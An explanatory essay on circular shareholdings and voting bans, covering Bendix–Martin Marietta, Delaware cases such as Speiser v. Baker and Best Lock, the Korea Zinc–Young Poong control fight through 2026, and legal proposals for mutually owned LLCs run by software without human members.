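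Bendix also argued that Martin Marietta's directors had to drop their offer because Bendix, now the majority shareholder, opposed it. Young doubted that Maryland law required directors to obey a majority shareholder. Even if it did, he wrote, they would have to consider the wishes of Bendix's shareholders, not its managers, because the shareholders were the real owners of Bendix's stake. He found that the directors, twelve of whom were not managers of Martin Marietta, reasonably believed their plan was best for those shareholders.

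Young's approach works only if people ultimately own the company that holds the shares. If Martin Marietta had bought all of Bendix, Bendix's only shareholder would have been Martin Marietta, the company whose shares Bendix held. With no outside Bendix shareholders to consider, a judge would have had to choose between two sets of managers.

Each side also argued that the other had no right to vote. Bendix said that Martin Marietta had become its subsidiary and so could not vote its Bendix shares. Martin Marietta could make the same argument against Bendix once it held a majority there. The Christian Science Monitor's *Allied absorbs Bendix; Martin Marietta goes free* reported that in the end neither company could vote the shares it controlled.

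Allied Corporation, which had entered the fight only that week to help Bendix, ended the contest by agreeing to buy the whole company before any court had to say what would happen if this continued. Allied then traded most of Bendix's Martin Marietta shares for all of Martin Marietta's Bendix shares. Aviation Week (1982) reported that Allied kept about 39 per cent of Martin Marietta, which stayed independent but had a large debt. Agee became second-in-command at Allied.

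The exchange undid the loop, but the cost of creating it remained. According to Time's *White Knights and Black Eyes*, Allied paid $2.3 billion for Bendix and its remaining stake in Martin Marietta, and took on $2 billion of debt. But Bendix's shares rose by 61 per cent during the fight.

### Why American law bans the votes

The rule behind both sides' arguments is older than cross-ownership. *Speiser v. Baker* (Allen, 1987), an opinion by the chancellor, or chief judge, of Delaware's Court of Chancery, traces it to an 1826 New York decision that a company's officers must not use shares the company has acquired to protect themselves from removal. It also quotes an 1888 opinion by William Howard Taft, then an Ohio judge and later president of the United States. Taft pointed out that dividends a company receives on its own shares go into its treasury and benefit every shareholder in proportion,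 while votes the directors cast on those shares benefit only the directors.

Until the end of the nineteenth century, American companies generally could not own shares in other companies. New Jersey changed this in 1896 and Delaware followed in 1899, which gave directors a new way to vote their own company's shares, through a subsidiary. In 1934 a Delaware court refused to count the votes of a subsidiary 99 per cent owned by its parent. It reasoned that the people running the parent were dictating those votes.

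Under section 160(c) of the Delaware Code, a company's shares now cannot be voted or counted towards a quorum if they belong to the company itself. The same rule applies if they belong to another company and the first company holds, directly or indirectly, a majority of the shares entitled to vote for that company's directors. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many other states use for their company law, has a similar rule.

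Many loops fall outside the ban because it normally applies only when one company holds a majority of another. Iwai's twelve companies would all keep their votes, and so would Allianz and Munich Re.

### Health-Chem's circle

Careful lawyers could also use the majority test to get around the ban. Marvin Speiser and Leon Baker controlled Health-Chem, a business listed on the American Stock Exchange, through a company called Health Med, whose only substantial asset was 42 per cent of Health-Chem. Most of the money invested in Health Med came from Health-Chem itself, which held its stake in Health Med through a wholly owned subsidiary, Medallion. The main figures below come from Allen, and the rest follow from them.

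| Shareholder | Votes in Health-Chem | Votes in Health Med | Health Med's dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 40% | – | – |
| Speiser | 10% | about 45.5% | 2.5% |
| Baker | 8% | about 45.5% | 2.5% |
| Health Med | 42% | – | – |
| Health-Chem, through Medallion | – | about 9% | 95% |

Health-Chem was entitled to 95 per cent of Health Med's dividends but had only about 9 per cent of the votes, because it held preferred stock. It could convert this stock at any time into ordinary shares with 95 per cent of the votes. If it did, section 160(c) would clearly stop Health Med from voting its 42 per cent of Health-Chem, and the public would have a majority of the remaining votes. Speiser was president of all three companies, and Health-Chem never converted its preferred stock.

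While the two men cooperated, they controlled 60 per cent of the votes at Health-Chem through Health Med's 42 per cent and their own 18. Allen puts their share of the equity at less than 35 per cent. Tracing the dividends around the loop gives about 33 per cent, because most of what Health-Chem paid to Health Med would come back to Health-Chem.

They then fell out. Health Med's votes, added to his own, would give Speiser a 52 per cent majority at Health-Chem, but would give Baker exactly half. As Health Med's president, Speiser appeared able to direct its votes, but Baker was its only other director. Baker could also prevent a Health Med shareholder meeting by staying away, because the company's charter required holders of a majority of each class of shares to attend, and he owned half of the ordinary shares.

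Health Med had not held an annual meeting for several years. Speiser asked the court to order one, probably so that he could vote Baker off the board with his own shares and Medallion's 9 per cent. Baker, who had helped to run the arrangement, asked the court to declare that Health Med could not vote its shares in Health-Chem.

The wording of the statute favored Speiser. Health-Chem did not hold a majority of the shares entitled to vote at Health Med, so the ban on a subsidiary's votes did not apply. Baker replied that an unconditional right to acquire a majority was an indirect way of holding one. Allen agreed with Speiser on this point. He explained that people plan companies and transactions around Delaware's company law, so they should be able to rely on its precise terms.

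But section 160(c) also bans votes on shares "belonging to the corporation". Allen thought this phrase had no precise meaning, so he considered the ban's purpose. The legislature had introduced the majority test in 1967 to identify some cases in which shares held by a subsidiary always belong to the parent. Allen saw no sign that the legislature meant to permit every other arrangement by which directors could vote their own company's shares. So shares held by a company that fails the majority test might still belong to the company that issued them.

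Allen concluded that, on the facts Baker alleged, the shares Health Med held belonged to Health-Chem. Health-Chem owned 95 per cent of Health Med's equity, and accounting rules already required it to treat those shares as its own. He saw no real purpose in the circular ownership except to "muffle the voice of the public shareholders".

Another reason Allen let Baker's claim proceed was that directors must use their powers for the company and its shareholders, even when they comply with the statute's wording. Converting the preferred stock would have given Health-Chem's public shareholders back their power to elect a board, and leaving it unconverted seemed to serve only Speiser. If Baker proved this, the court could order Health-Chem to convert the stock.

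Speiser still got his meeting. Allen described a shareholder's right to an overdue annual meeting as "virtually absolute", even if Baker would probably lose his seat as a result. He did not finally decide who could vote at Health-Chem, because he was ruling on pretrial motions and had to assume that Baker's allegations were true.

The case supports the view that whoever votes the looped shares is in control. Speiser and Baker had no majority of Health-Chem's equity, and Health Med had no business of its own, so control depended on who could tell Health Med how to vote. The circle had worked for some years without any complaint from the public shareholders about the unconverted stock, and several asked to join the case only after the two insiders began fighting each other.

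### When each company holds a majority

The Court of Chancery first ruled on a circle of majority holdings in 2001, in *In re Best Lock Corporation Shareholder Litigation* (Chandler, 2001). Frank E. Best, Inc. owned most of Best Universal Lock, which owned most of Best Lock, the company that made the locks. The public owned the remaining shares. Frank Best, who designed the original lock, had set up this chain in the 1920s to raise money without giving up control.

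His grandson Russell Best later made the ownership circular by having Best Lock buy shares in Frank E. Best, the company at the top of the chain. According to the minority shareholders, Best Lock held about 54 per cent of that company in August 1997. Best Lock then sold 23,000 of these shares to a company that Russell Best and his wife, Mariea, controlled, reducing its stake to 49.5 per cent. The following year the couple used their voting power to force out the public shareholders for cash.

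The minority shareholders argued that while the circle was closed, each company was a subsidiary of the others, so the shares they held in one another could not be voted. On this view, the public controlled Best Universal Lock and Best Lock with stakes of about 14 and 20 per cent, because no one else could vote a larger block. They argued that the sale of the 23,000 shares then took that control away.

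Chandler rejected this. He started from the top of the chain, where Frank E. Best controlled the other two companies. Best Lock was therefore a subsidiary of Frank E. Best and could not vote its shares in that company. The ban applies only if a company holds a majority of another's shares *entitled to vote*, and Best Lock's shares in Frank E. Best had no votes. So Frank E. Best did not become Best Lock's subsidiary, and it could still vote its own shares further down the chain.

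He also thought removing all of the looped votes would be unfair. Shareholders of Frank E. Best had invested in a company whose only substantial asset was a controlling stake, and they would have lost that control to small minorities in the other two companies, who would have paid nothing for it. In his view, the ban had achieved its purpose once the directors at the top could no longer use Best Lock's shares to re-elect themselves.

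Chandler's approach would probably have favoured Bendix in 1982. Bendix held a majority of Martin Marietta's shares before Martin Marietta bought its block of Bendix shares, so that block would have had no votes from the start. But Maryland law governed Bendix's right to vote its Martin Marietta shares, and a Maryland court might have reasoned differently.

The ban can also help an insider. With Best Lock's shares excluded, only about 46 per cent of the top company's shares could vote. Russell Best, the largest shareholder outside the loop, owned or controlled about 28 per cent of the equity, so he had roughly three fifths of the votes. The other shareholders outside the loop gained votes in the same proportion, as Jardine Matheson's shareholders did when it cancelled its looped shares. Chandler accepted this result under section 160(c), but let the minority shareholders continue with their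 claim that the Bests had acted disloyally. The couple would have to prove that the share sale and the buyout had been fair.

### A closed loop under the ban

The ban changes who controls two companies that own nearly all of each other. Suppose A owns all of B, and B owns 99 per cent of A while one outsider owns the other 1 per cent. Without the ban, the outsider has no influence. With it, B cannot vote its shares in A, so the outsider has the only usable votes and can choose A's directors, who in turn choose B's.

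The owner of the last outside share can dismiss the board and have everything paid out, so the share is very hard to buy cheaply. If the owner sells it to B anyway, perhaps because the boards pay well, A loses its only voter.

The outcome depends on how a court reads section 160(c), whose majority test is circular. If A can vote its shares in B, then A holds all of B's votes, and B cannot vote its shares in A. The same reasoning bars A from voting if B can vote. Both results are consistent, and when the companies are identical, the wording gives no basis for choosing between them. In Best Lock, the parent could be identified from the group's history, but two companies that built up equal stakes at the same pace would have no such history.

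Allen's reading of "belonging to" suggests instead that neither company could vote its shares in the other. Each company owns all of the other's equity, so the shares that B holds in A belong in substance to A, and the shares that A holds in B belong in substance to B. Chandler refused to remove both sets of votes partly because this would have hurt outside investors in the parent, but that objection does not apply to a fully closed loop, which has no outside investors.

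| Looped votes allowed | Who can elect A's board | Who can elect B's board |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies' votes | B's board | A's board |
| Only A's votes in B | nobody | A's board |
| Neither company's votes | nobody | nobody |

Under either reading of the ban, at least one company has no voters. Its directors stay in office under the holdover rule and can normally fill vacancies themselves. If neither company can vote, both boards are in this position. If only A can vote, A's directors control both companies and no shareholder can remove them.

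The ban is meant to stop directors from entrenching themselves, and it does so by leaving the decision to the other shareholders. Here there are no other shareholders, so the ban may make A's directors safer. Without it, one board could at least lose its seats in a quarrel between the two.

### What a court could do

An order to hold the annual meeting gave Speiser what he wanted, but it would not help a company in which no one can vote. The court can declare which shares may vote, which helps only if it finds that some can. If none can, the court would need to change who owns the shares or who runs the company.

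Allen's willingness to order a conversion of Health-Chem's stock suggests that a court might order B to sell its shares in A if it found that the directors were keeping the loop closed only to protect themselves. The shares would regain their votes once they left the loop. Chandler noted that Best Lock's majority stake in its parent carried no control while Best Lock held it, but would have given control to any buyer outside the chain.

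The directors could arrange such a sale themselves and, by choosing the buyer, in effect choose who controlled both companies. The buyer could be a business of their own, as in Best Lock. Outside shareholders could sue over that sale, but a fully closed loop has no outside shareholders.

The Delaware Code also allows the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian to run a company. A shareholder can ask for one if the shareholders are so divided that they fail to elect new directors, or if a board deadlock that the shareholders cannot end threatens the business with irreparable harm. The provision for failed elections fits a closed loop poorly, because a single shareholder with no vote is not divided. The deadlock provision fits better, but it does not help when the directors agree.

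People outside the loop have fewer options. Creditors can ask the court to appoint a receiver if the company is insolvent. Delaware's attorney general can ask the court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers, but that would end the company instead of giving it a new board.

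## Korea Zinc and Young Poong since 2025

Korean law, like Delaware's, takes away some votes when companies hold shares in each other, but at a much smaller stake. In January 2025 the managers of Korea Zinc, a metal smelting company, used the Korean rule against the company's largest shareholder, which wanted to replace them. They completed a loop of share ownership the day before a shareholder meeting, and the courts were still dealing with the consequences almost two years later.

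The shareholder was Young Poong, which held about 25.4 per cent of Korea Zinc. In September 2024 it had agreed with MBK Partners, a private equity firm, to bid for more shares and take over the management. Korea Zinc's chairman, Choi Yun-beom, resisted with the help of friendly shareholders. Neither side has reached a majority. In December 2026 Young Poong and MBK had 42.1 per cent and Choi's side had 38.8 per cent, according to *지분 앞서고도 경영권 확보 난항* (Jeon So-yeon, 2026).

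### The 10 per cent rule

Under article 369(3) of Korea's Commercial Act, if company A, alone or with its subsidiaries, holds more than 10 per cent of company B, B cannot vote its shares in A (Lee Seung-yong, 2026, *법원 제동에 고려아연 즉각 항소*).

Young Poong owns 25.4 per cent of Korea Zinc, which would normally give it 25.4 per cent of the votes. If a Korea Zinc subsidiary buys just over 10 per cent of Young Poong, Young Poong keeps its Korea Zinc shares and the dividends on them, but those shares lose their votes and no longer count towards the total number of votes. Young Poong cannot prevent this, because it cannot stop its own shareholders from selling.

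The rule applies in both directions. Young Poong held more than 10 per cent of Korea Zinc, so Korea Zinc could not have voted any Young Poong shares that it owned directly. But when both companies lose their votes, the one attempting a takeover loses more. Young Poong needed its votes in Korea Zinc to replace the board, whereas Korea Zinc's managers had little use for votes in Young Poong.

Unlike Delaware's ban, the Korean rule would have stopped Allianz and Munich Re from voting their shares in each other. Neither would have stopped Iwai's twelve companies from voting their 5 per cent stakes.

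Korea Zinc made the purchase through an Australian company. Jeon So-yeon (2026) explains in *호주 계열사 거쳐 영풍 의결권 봉쇄* that South Korea's competition law bans mutual shareholdings and new circular ones, but only among domestic affiliates. A loop through Australia therefore seemed to avoid the ban while still triggering the rule on votes.

### The meeting of January 2025

Sun Metals Corporation (SMC), which Korea Zinc owned through another subsidiary, bought 10.33 per cent of Young Poong the day before Korea Zinc's extraordinary shareholder meeting. Korea Zinc owned SMC, SMC now owned part of Young Poong, and Young Poong owned part of Korea Zinc. Young Poong had almost no time to go to court or reduce SMC's stake before the meeting. At the meeting, Korea Zinc refused to count Young Poong's votes.

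The table uses the stakes reported in December 2026 to show roughly how much this mattered. It is only an illustration, because the stakes were different in January 2025. It assumes that Young Poong's 25.4 per cent is part of the alliance's 42.1 per cent and that shareholders cast every vote they have.

| | Young Poong votes | Young Poong cannot vote |
|---|---|---|
| Choi's side | 38.8% | 52.0% |
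| Young Poong and MBK | 42.1% | 22.4% |
| Other shareholders | 19.1% | 25.6% |

Choi's side is the smaller of the two blocs when Young Poong votes, and it needs the support of holders of about three fifths of the other shares for a majority. If Young Poong does not vote, Choi's side has a majority on its own.

Whether Young Poong can vote matters even more for changes to the company's charter, which in South Korea need two thirds of the votes cast. If it can, Choi's side and all the other shareholders together have only 57.9 per cent, so the alliance can block any change. Without Young Poong's votes, their share rises to 77.6 per cent, which is enough to pass one.

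Korea Zinc's managers wanted one such change, a limit on the number of directors. Without a limit, a shareholder with enough votes can add new directors until they outnumber the old ones. If there is a limit and the board is full, the shareholder has to wait for directors' terms to end or win the two-thirds vote that Korean law requires to dismiss a director early.

The incumbents at Jardine Matheson won by voting cross-held shares. SMC had no votes at Korea Zinc's meeting because its shares were in Young Poong. The loop helped Choi only by removing the votes of his opponent, Young Poong, which raised the weight of each remaining vote by about a third.

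This tactic works only if managers have allies among the remaining shareholders. If Choi's side had held 20 per cent instead of 38.8, it would have had about 27 per cent of the votes after blocking Young Poong's, and the other shareholders could still have rejected its candidates. Managers who vote looped shares, by contrast, can win without outside support if the looped stake is large enough.

Young Poong and MBK say that the two attempts to stop Young Poong from voting its Korea Zinc shares, in January and March 2025, used 57 billion won of Korea Zinc's money. Young Poong owns a quarter of Korea Zinc, so it in effect supplied a quarter of that sum. The money bought shares in Young Poong, but Korea Zinc probably would not have wanted them as an investment.

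### The 1,350 shares

In March 2025 a court suspended some of the January meeting's resolutions. *영풍 의결권 막은 고려아연 주총 결의 취소* (Jeon Jun-gang, 2026) describes how Korea Zinc then changed the loop. SMC transferred its Young Poong shares as a dividend to another Australian subsidiary, Sun Metals Holdings (SMH). Korea Zinc hoped that SMH would count as a subsidiary under the rule even if SMC did not.

Young Poong had one more chance to avoid losing its votes at Korea Zinc's annual meeting on 28 March. At its own annual meeting the day before, it approved a dividend of new shares, which reduced SMH's stake in it from 10.33 to 9.96 per cent. A share dividend doesn't change anyone's percentage if all shareholders receive it in proportion, so SMH must have received less than its proportional share, or nothing, perhaps because it had acquired its stake too late to qualify.

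With SMH's stake in Young Poong at 9.96 per cent, the rule no longer applied. *주총 직전 지분 샀다* (Jeon So-yeon, 2026) reports that SMH bought another 1,350 shares on 28 March, about 0.07 per cent of Young Poong, which took its stake to 10.03 per cent. Korea Zinc's meeting, due to start at 9 a.m., opened at 11.32, and because of the purchase Young Poong again could not cast its votes, a quarter of the total.

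Young Poong used its earlier meeting to break the loop, but that gave Korea Zinc a day to repair it. Under a rule with a fixed threshold, the side that can trade last before the votes are counted has the advantage. In the Bendix contest, the timing of meetings mattered because each side wanted to replace the other's board first.

At the March meeting, shareholders limited the board to 19 directors and elected several directors and members of the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts. Korea Zinc argues that its present management gets its authority from this meeting, not the one in January.

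### What the courts decided

The two meetings led to separate cases, because the shares had moved from SMC to SMH in between.

| Date | Meeting in dispute | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | January 2025 | A court suspends some of the resolutions |
| April 2026 | March 2025 | The Supreme Court finally rejects a request for a temporary order letting Young Poong vote |
| 10 July 2026 | January 2025 | The Seoul Central District Court orders Korea Zinc's chief executive to pay Young Poong damages |
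| 28 August 2026 | January 2025 | The Supreme Court upholds the finding that SMC is not a subsidiary under the rule |
| 12 November 2026 | March 2025 | The Seoul Central District Court cancels the limit on directors and the elections |

In the dispute over January, the courts had to decide whether SMC, an Australian company, counted as a subsidiary under the Commercial Act's rule. They asked whether it was the same as, or most similar to, a Korean stock company, and decided that it was not. *Supreme Court rules Korea Zinc's SMC-based restriction of Young Poong's voting rights* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court found no error in that conclusion. The loop therefore had no effect on Young Poong's votes, even though Korea Zinc owned SMC and SMC owned more than 10 per cent of Young Poong.

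The chief executive, Park Ki-deok, had chaired the January meeting. In July 2026 the district court ruled that restricting Young Poong's voting rights had been unlawful and ordered Park to pay Young Poong 100 million won plus interest (Yang Gil-mo 2026, *법원 "고려아연, 영풍 의결권 제한은 불법"*). That is less than 0.2% of what Young Poong and MBK say the company spent on the scheme.

These victories did not give Young Poong control of the board. Korea Zinc said the August decision concerned only SMC's legal form at the time of the January meeting, according to Hong Seong-hyo (2026), *'SMC 의결권 제한' 원심 유지*. By then, shareholders had elected directors at the March meeting with the help of SMH's stake, and the Supreme Court had refused to intervene in that case.

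The November ruling on the March meeting went further. The judges rejected Young Poong's argument that the shareholdings did not meet the rule's requirements, but held that Korea Zinc could not use the rule to take away an existing shareholder's votes to defend its management's control. They did not give detailed reasons when they announced the decision. Jeon Jun-gang (2026) reports in *영풍·MBK, 고려아연 감사위원 4명 중 3명 직무정지 신청* that they regarded Korea Zinc's conduct as an abuse of rights.

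Korea Zinc has said it will appeal. It argues that courts should apply the rule objectively and consistently, whatever a company's motive for creating the mutual holding. It also says the November ruling conflicts with the Supreme Court's precedents and its April decision. But the April decision concerned a temporary order, while the November ruling followed a full trial of whether the resolutions should stand.

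A practical argument for Korea Zinc's reading is that the chair of a meeting has to know which shares can vote before counting them. The chair can easily verify a stake of 10.03 per cent, but establishing the motive behind it may take years. The district court took almost twenty months to decide that Young Poong should have been allowed to vote in March 2025.

Young Poong has the better argument about the purpose of a ban on looped votes. It says that Korea Zinc created the mere appearance of a mutual holding to deprive it of its shareholder rights. Korea Zinc's 10 per cent stake in Young Poong gave Korea Zinc's managers no influence over how Young Poong voted, and Young Poong was trying to remove them. Stopping it from voting therefore protected the managers from an independent shareholder, which is the opposite of what the ban should do. Allen also looked beyond a statute's wording to its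 purpose in the Health-Chem case, but he did so to take votes away from the loop.

By early December 2026, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission had not ruled on whether Korea Zinc broke competition law. The law bans domestic circular shareholdings, and the commission must decide whether Korea Zinc unlawfully evaded that ban with a loop that passed through Australia. The commission's investigators had finished their report by the end of August. Korea Zinc says the Supreme Court, in the case about the March meeting, already found it hard to see the share purchases as a violation. It also argues that the August decision on SMC has no bearing on the commission's case, while Young Poong and MBK say the two are closely connected.

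### Who holds the board

Choi's side still controls the board. A meeting on 9 September 2026 filled the nineteenth seat and gave his side 12 directors (Park, 2026, *Korea Zinc chairman's camp strengthens board control after winning audit committee seat*). The alliance has the other seven.

Before that meeting, Young Poong and MBK asked the Seoul Central District Court to stop Choi's allies from voting, alleging that the allies had misreported who was financing a purchase of 419,082 Korea Zinc shares. The court refused on 4 September. It found the disclosures adequate and doubted that the lender's identity was important enough to justify taking away votes (Hong Seong-hyo, 2026, *법원, MBK·영풍 고려아연 의결권 금지 가처분 전부 기각*).

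The September election was for a seat on the audit committee, where another Korean rule caps the votes of large shareholders and their associates at 3 per cent. The cap greatly reduced the influence of both blocs and left the choice largely to smaller shareholders and institutions. The management's candidate, Baek In-kyoo, received 81.8 per cent of the votes represented, and the alliance's candidate received 27.9 per cent. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because shareholders could vote for both candidates, as the state-run National Pension Service did.

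Byun (2026), in *Korea Zinc audit panel win shifts balance in control battle*, puts Baek's support at 98.3 per cent among foreign shareholders and 79.1 per cent among the individual investors who took part. This is the best evidence that Choi has support outside his own bloc. It does not show that he would have won in 2025 without the loop, because shareholders were choosing one auditor on his qualifications, after record first-half profits. A vote on limiting the board's size would have been much harder to win, because Young Poong and MBK could have blocked it by themselves.

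The November ruling threatens this majority but is not final, so Young Poong and its partners asked the court on 16 November to suspend six directors, including Park Ki-deok, until the case ends. If the court agrees and all six are on Choi's side, he will have six active directors against the alliance's seven. The applicants also asked the court to appoint a temporary chief executive and two temporary audit committee members, whose votes could decide disputes between the two sides.

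An appeal could outlast the directors' terms, and at least three of the six terms end on 28 March 2027. Even if the courts ultimately cancel the 2025 elections, Choi's side will have had most of the benefit of winning them. Lee Seung-yong (2026), in *최윤범 경영권 방어 '중대 기로'*, counts nine directors whose terms expire at the next annual meeting, and expects the National Pension Service and other large shareholders to be decisive.

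Choi also won a separate case the day after the November ruling. An appeal court reversed the lower court's decision and rejected Young Poong's attempt to invalidate an earlier issue of new Korea Zinc shares, according to Ban Jin-uk's *하루 만에 반격 성공한 고려아연* (2026).

If the alliance wins, Young Poong may have less control than its stake suggests. Song Dae-seong (2026), in *주식은 영풍에, 표결은 MBK 뜻대로*, describes the reported terms of Young Poong's agreement with MBK. The partners vote together on MBK's proposals, and MBK decides how to vote the shares it has an option to buy from Young Poong, even while Young Poong still owns them. MBK would choose the chief executive after consulting Young Poong, and the head of finance without having to consult it. Among the directors the alliance elects, MBK must always have one more than Young Poong.

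## Two limited liability companies run by software

The two sides at Korea Zinc are fighting over votes, as the rivals did at Jardine Matheson and Bendix. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has proposed a fully closed loop of two companies in which nobody needs to vote. Both are limited liability companies (LLCs), an American legal form whose founders can write most of the internal rules themselves. An LLC's owners, called members, are not personally liable for its debts. A private contract called the operating agreement sets out who or what makes the company's decisions.

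### How the pair works

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A founder creates two LLCs, A and B, and is at first the only member of each.
2. The founder gives each company an operating agreement, which can leave all its decisions to a computer program.
3. A admits B as a member, and B admits A.
4. The founder withdraws from both.

Each company now has a single member, the other company, and neither has a human one.

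American law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a program cannot own a house or sign a lease. An LLC can do both, and its operating agreement can commit the company to act on the program's output, much as a contract can tie a manager's bonus to a formula. In practice, the program can then buy, sell and sue in the company's name.

The program can be simple. Bayern's examples include an online broker of cloud computing and an escrow agent, which holds money until both sides of a deal have done their part. But someone must be able to prove to a court what the program decided. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an agreement that relied on one would have to specify which answer counts. Lauren Scholz, a colleague of Bayern's, has argued that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts already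 enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make this one as precise as necessary.

People would still do much of the work. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), quotes an example of Bayern's in which software runs a network of vending machines. It hires people to stock the machines, checks that they have done so and pays them in Bitcoin. LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, adds that such a company could hire people to open bank accounts, meet customers and appear in court. They would carry out the program's instructions but have no power to change the program.

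### Why the companies own each other

The pair is Bayern's fallback. He would prefer a single LLC with no members, which the founder sets up in the same way, supplies with the program's equipment and intellectual property, and then leaves. But an LLC without members may not last. More than twenty states base their LLC law on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which an LLC dissolves by default after 90 consecutive days without a member. New York allows 180 days or another period set in the operating agreement.

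*Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) argues that an operating agreement can change or remove the 90-day limit. The model statute supports this argument, because its list of rules that an agreement cannot change does not include the 90-day rule. According to the official comment on the section containing the 90-day rule, only that section's provisions on dissolution by a court or by state officials are mandatory.

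With the pair, the founder does not need to win this argument, because A and B admit each other before the founder leaves and so each always has a member. Bayern had already mentioned the idea in a footnote to *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), as a way to get much the same result in a state that does not permit memberless LLCs.

If A ceases to exist, B loses its only member, and the 90-day period begins unless B's agreement provides otherwise. A larger group in which every company had several others as members would be less vulnerable to the loss of one company.

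The founder may also keep receiving money after withdrawing. By default, the model statute divides an LLC's payments to its owners equally among current and former members. The founder gets half of whatever A pays out, and eventually all of it if both companies keep paying out the rest. So unless the operating agreements override the default, the founder keeps all the cash-flow rights without being a member of either company, though the program decides whether to pay anything out.

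The founder could instead remain the only member of a single LLC, but could then rewrite the agreement at any time and take the company's gains. Bayern also describes ways to leave human members powerless. In his most extreme example, an LLC has 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and paid a small sum to join. Any decision needs the consent of 990 members, and 20 members have agreed in advance always to vote no, so at least ten of those 20 would have to break their promise before anything could change.

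### Control without a vote

Delaware's ban on looped votes applies to corporations, and Bayern notes that LLC statutes typically have no equivalent. A similar ban for LLCs would make little difference to his arrangement, because the operating agreements already specify what makes each company's decisions, and neither company needs to vote as a member of the other. The companies have no directors to elect and no terms of office that expire. LLC statutes do not ordinarily require an annual meeting, so a court would have no overdue meeting to order.

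In a loop of corporations, each board depends on the support of whoever votes the looped shares. If A and B are run by the same program and have the same operating agreement, there is no second board that could disagree.

Membership still matters in one respect, because the only member of an LLC can normally rewrite its operating agreement. A and B are each other's only members, and the program decides for both, so it could have each company rewrite the other's agreement, including the rule that puts the program in charge. Under the model statute, the founder can prevent this by having both agreements require an outsider's approval for any amendment.

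Control of the two companies therefore starts with the founder, who writes the agreements, picks the program, sets its goals and decides whether anyone may replace it. If the agreements rule out amendments, nobody inside the companies can replace the program, and the founder's instructions bind the companies indefinitely. Property lawyers call this dead-hand control, and Bayern accepts that it may be a problem. If the program may amend the agreements, it can choose its own successor. If someone outside the companies can alter the program, that person can change what both companies do without being a member of either.

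Bayern's *Business Law Beyond Business* (2021) gives an example of the same kind of control without software. A woman whose mental abilities are declining has a pension of $120,000 a year. Before she accepts a legal guardian, she transfers the pension to an LLC whose operating agreement requires it to act on her wishes. She is not a member and cannot amend the agreement, yet she decides what the company does with the money.

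The founder of a pair of software-run companies could use the same device. Bayern points out that the "algorithm" in an operating agreement can be any procedure, including one that people carry out. The founder could therefore give daily orders to two companies that have no human members, and an ownership diagram would not show this.

### A corporation without a board

In 2015 Bayern thought that a corporation could not work this way, because its directors have to be human. LoPucki disagrees. Under the Delaware Code, a board runs the company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the code or in the company's certificate of incorporation. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate states that BA 230 LLC manages it in place of a board. Delaware's secretary of state granted the charter.

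If the certificate is valid, Dan-Cohen's imaginary Personless Corporation would not need a human director. State officials accepted the filing, but a judge could still hold that a Delaware corporation needs people in its management.

LoPucki then describes two corporations whose certificates each name the other as manager. The first owns all of the second's shares and issues none of its own. The ban on looped votes would not matter, because each company would run the other under a management contract. LoPucki relies on a Delaware doctrine that a step valid under one section of the code remains valid even if another section forbids the same result.

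Allen did not let the wording of the ban settle the Health-Chem case, but he was protecting public shareholders, and LoPucki's pair has none.

Brensing (2026) describes a possible newer test, a pilot project still under development that uses limited companies in the European Union. Brensing favours structured cooperation between humans and AI systems over an emphasis on controlling them. Bayern has also kept writing about companies run by software. His CV lists a 2025 handbook chapter on the algorithmic governance of businesses, and his article *Autonomous Organizations and the Decline of Anthropocentric Law* appeared in 2026 (Florida State University College of Law, 2026).

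### Would a court let the companies continue?

Bayern wrote his 2019 essay largely to answer the lawyer Matthew Scherer, who had argued that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member left. Some of Scherer's arguments concern the wording of the statutes. For example, New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so in his view an organisation with no members is no longer an LLC.

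Bayern replies that this definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute lets an LLC survive for a time without members. Virginia and the model statute also let founders create an LLC before it has members. These provisions serve shelf companies, which founders register in advance and keep until needed.

Bayern has the stronger argument, but it is limited. The statutes plainly allow an LLC to have no members for a while, but it is less clear that any legislature meant to allow an LLC that would never have a member again. Bayern concedes that a shelf company, which is kept until someone takes ownership, differs from a company that software runs permanently.

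Most of this does not affect the pair, because both companies always have a member. LoPucki finds the memberless LLC questionable and cites Scherer's objections to it, but thinks the pair is probably possible under the LLC statutes of all or nearly all states. The statutes require a member, but that member can be another LLC. LoPucki's agreement carries some weight, because he regards companies run by software as a threat to humanity and would have welcomed a flaw in the argument.

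Scherer's broader objection does apply to the pair. He thinks legislatures meant humans to have ultimate control over LLCs, and that judges would reject a reading of the statutes that removed that control, because the result would be absurd. Bayern answers that single-owner companies also once looked like an abuse of the law and are now common.

Bayern also asks how the question would reach a judge. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company and sue. He doubts that they would have any legal claim, since nobody has wronged them. He also doubts that a judge would want to give the house back to a seller who has already been paid in full.

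The example shows why a court might leave past deals alone, but a judge could stop the company without undoing the sale. Bayern himself explains that a dissolved LLC enters a winding-up period, sometimes lasting years, in which it can still sell property, pay its debts and appear in court. A judge could therefore order both companies to close. Under the model statute's default rules, the founder would then have a claim on whatever was left.

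Both men are predicting whether a judge would do this. The statutes firmly support Bayern's case for the pair up to the point where the founder leaves. After that, it depends on judges continuing to treat LLC law as a branch of contract law even when no human party to the contract remains.

### If one state says yes

Bayern argues that the pair needs the approval of only one state. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so he expects other states to recognise a pair that is valid in that state.

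This doctrine is well established, and the Delaware Supreme Court has already applied it to companies that own shares in each other. In the 1987 case, which LoPucki cites, a Delaware company owned shares in its Panamanian parent. The court ruled that Panama's law governed the parent and let the subsidiary vote those shares, although Delaware's own law would have forbidden it. But the dispute was over who could vote in a company with human shareholders. Judges might be less willing to defer to another state on whether a company needs any people at all.

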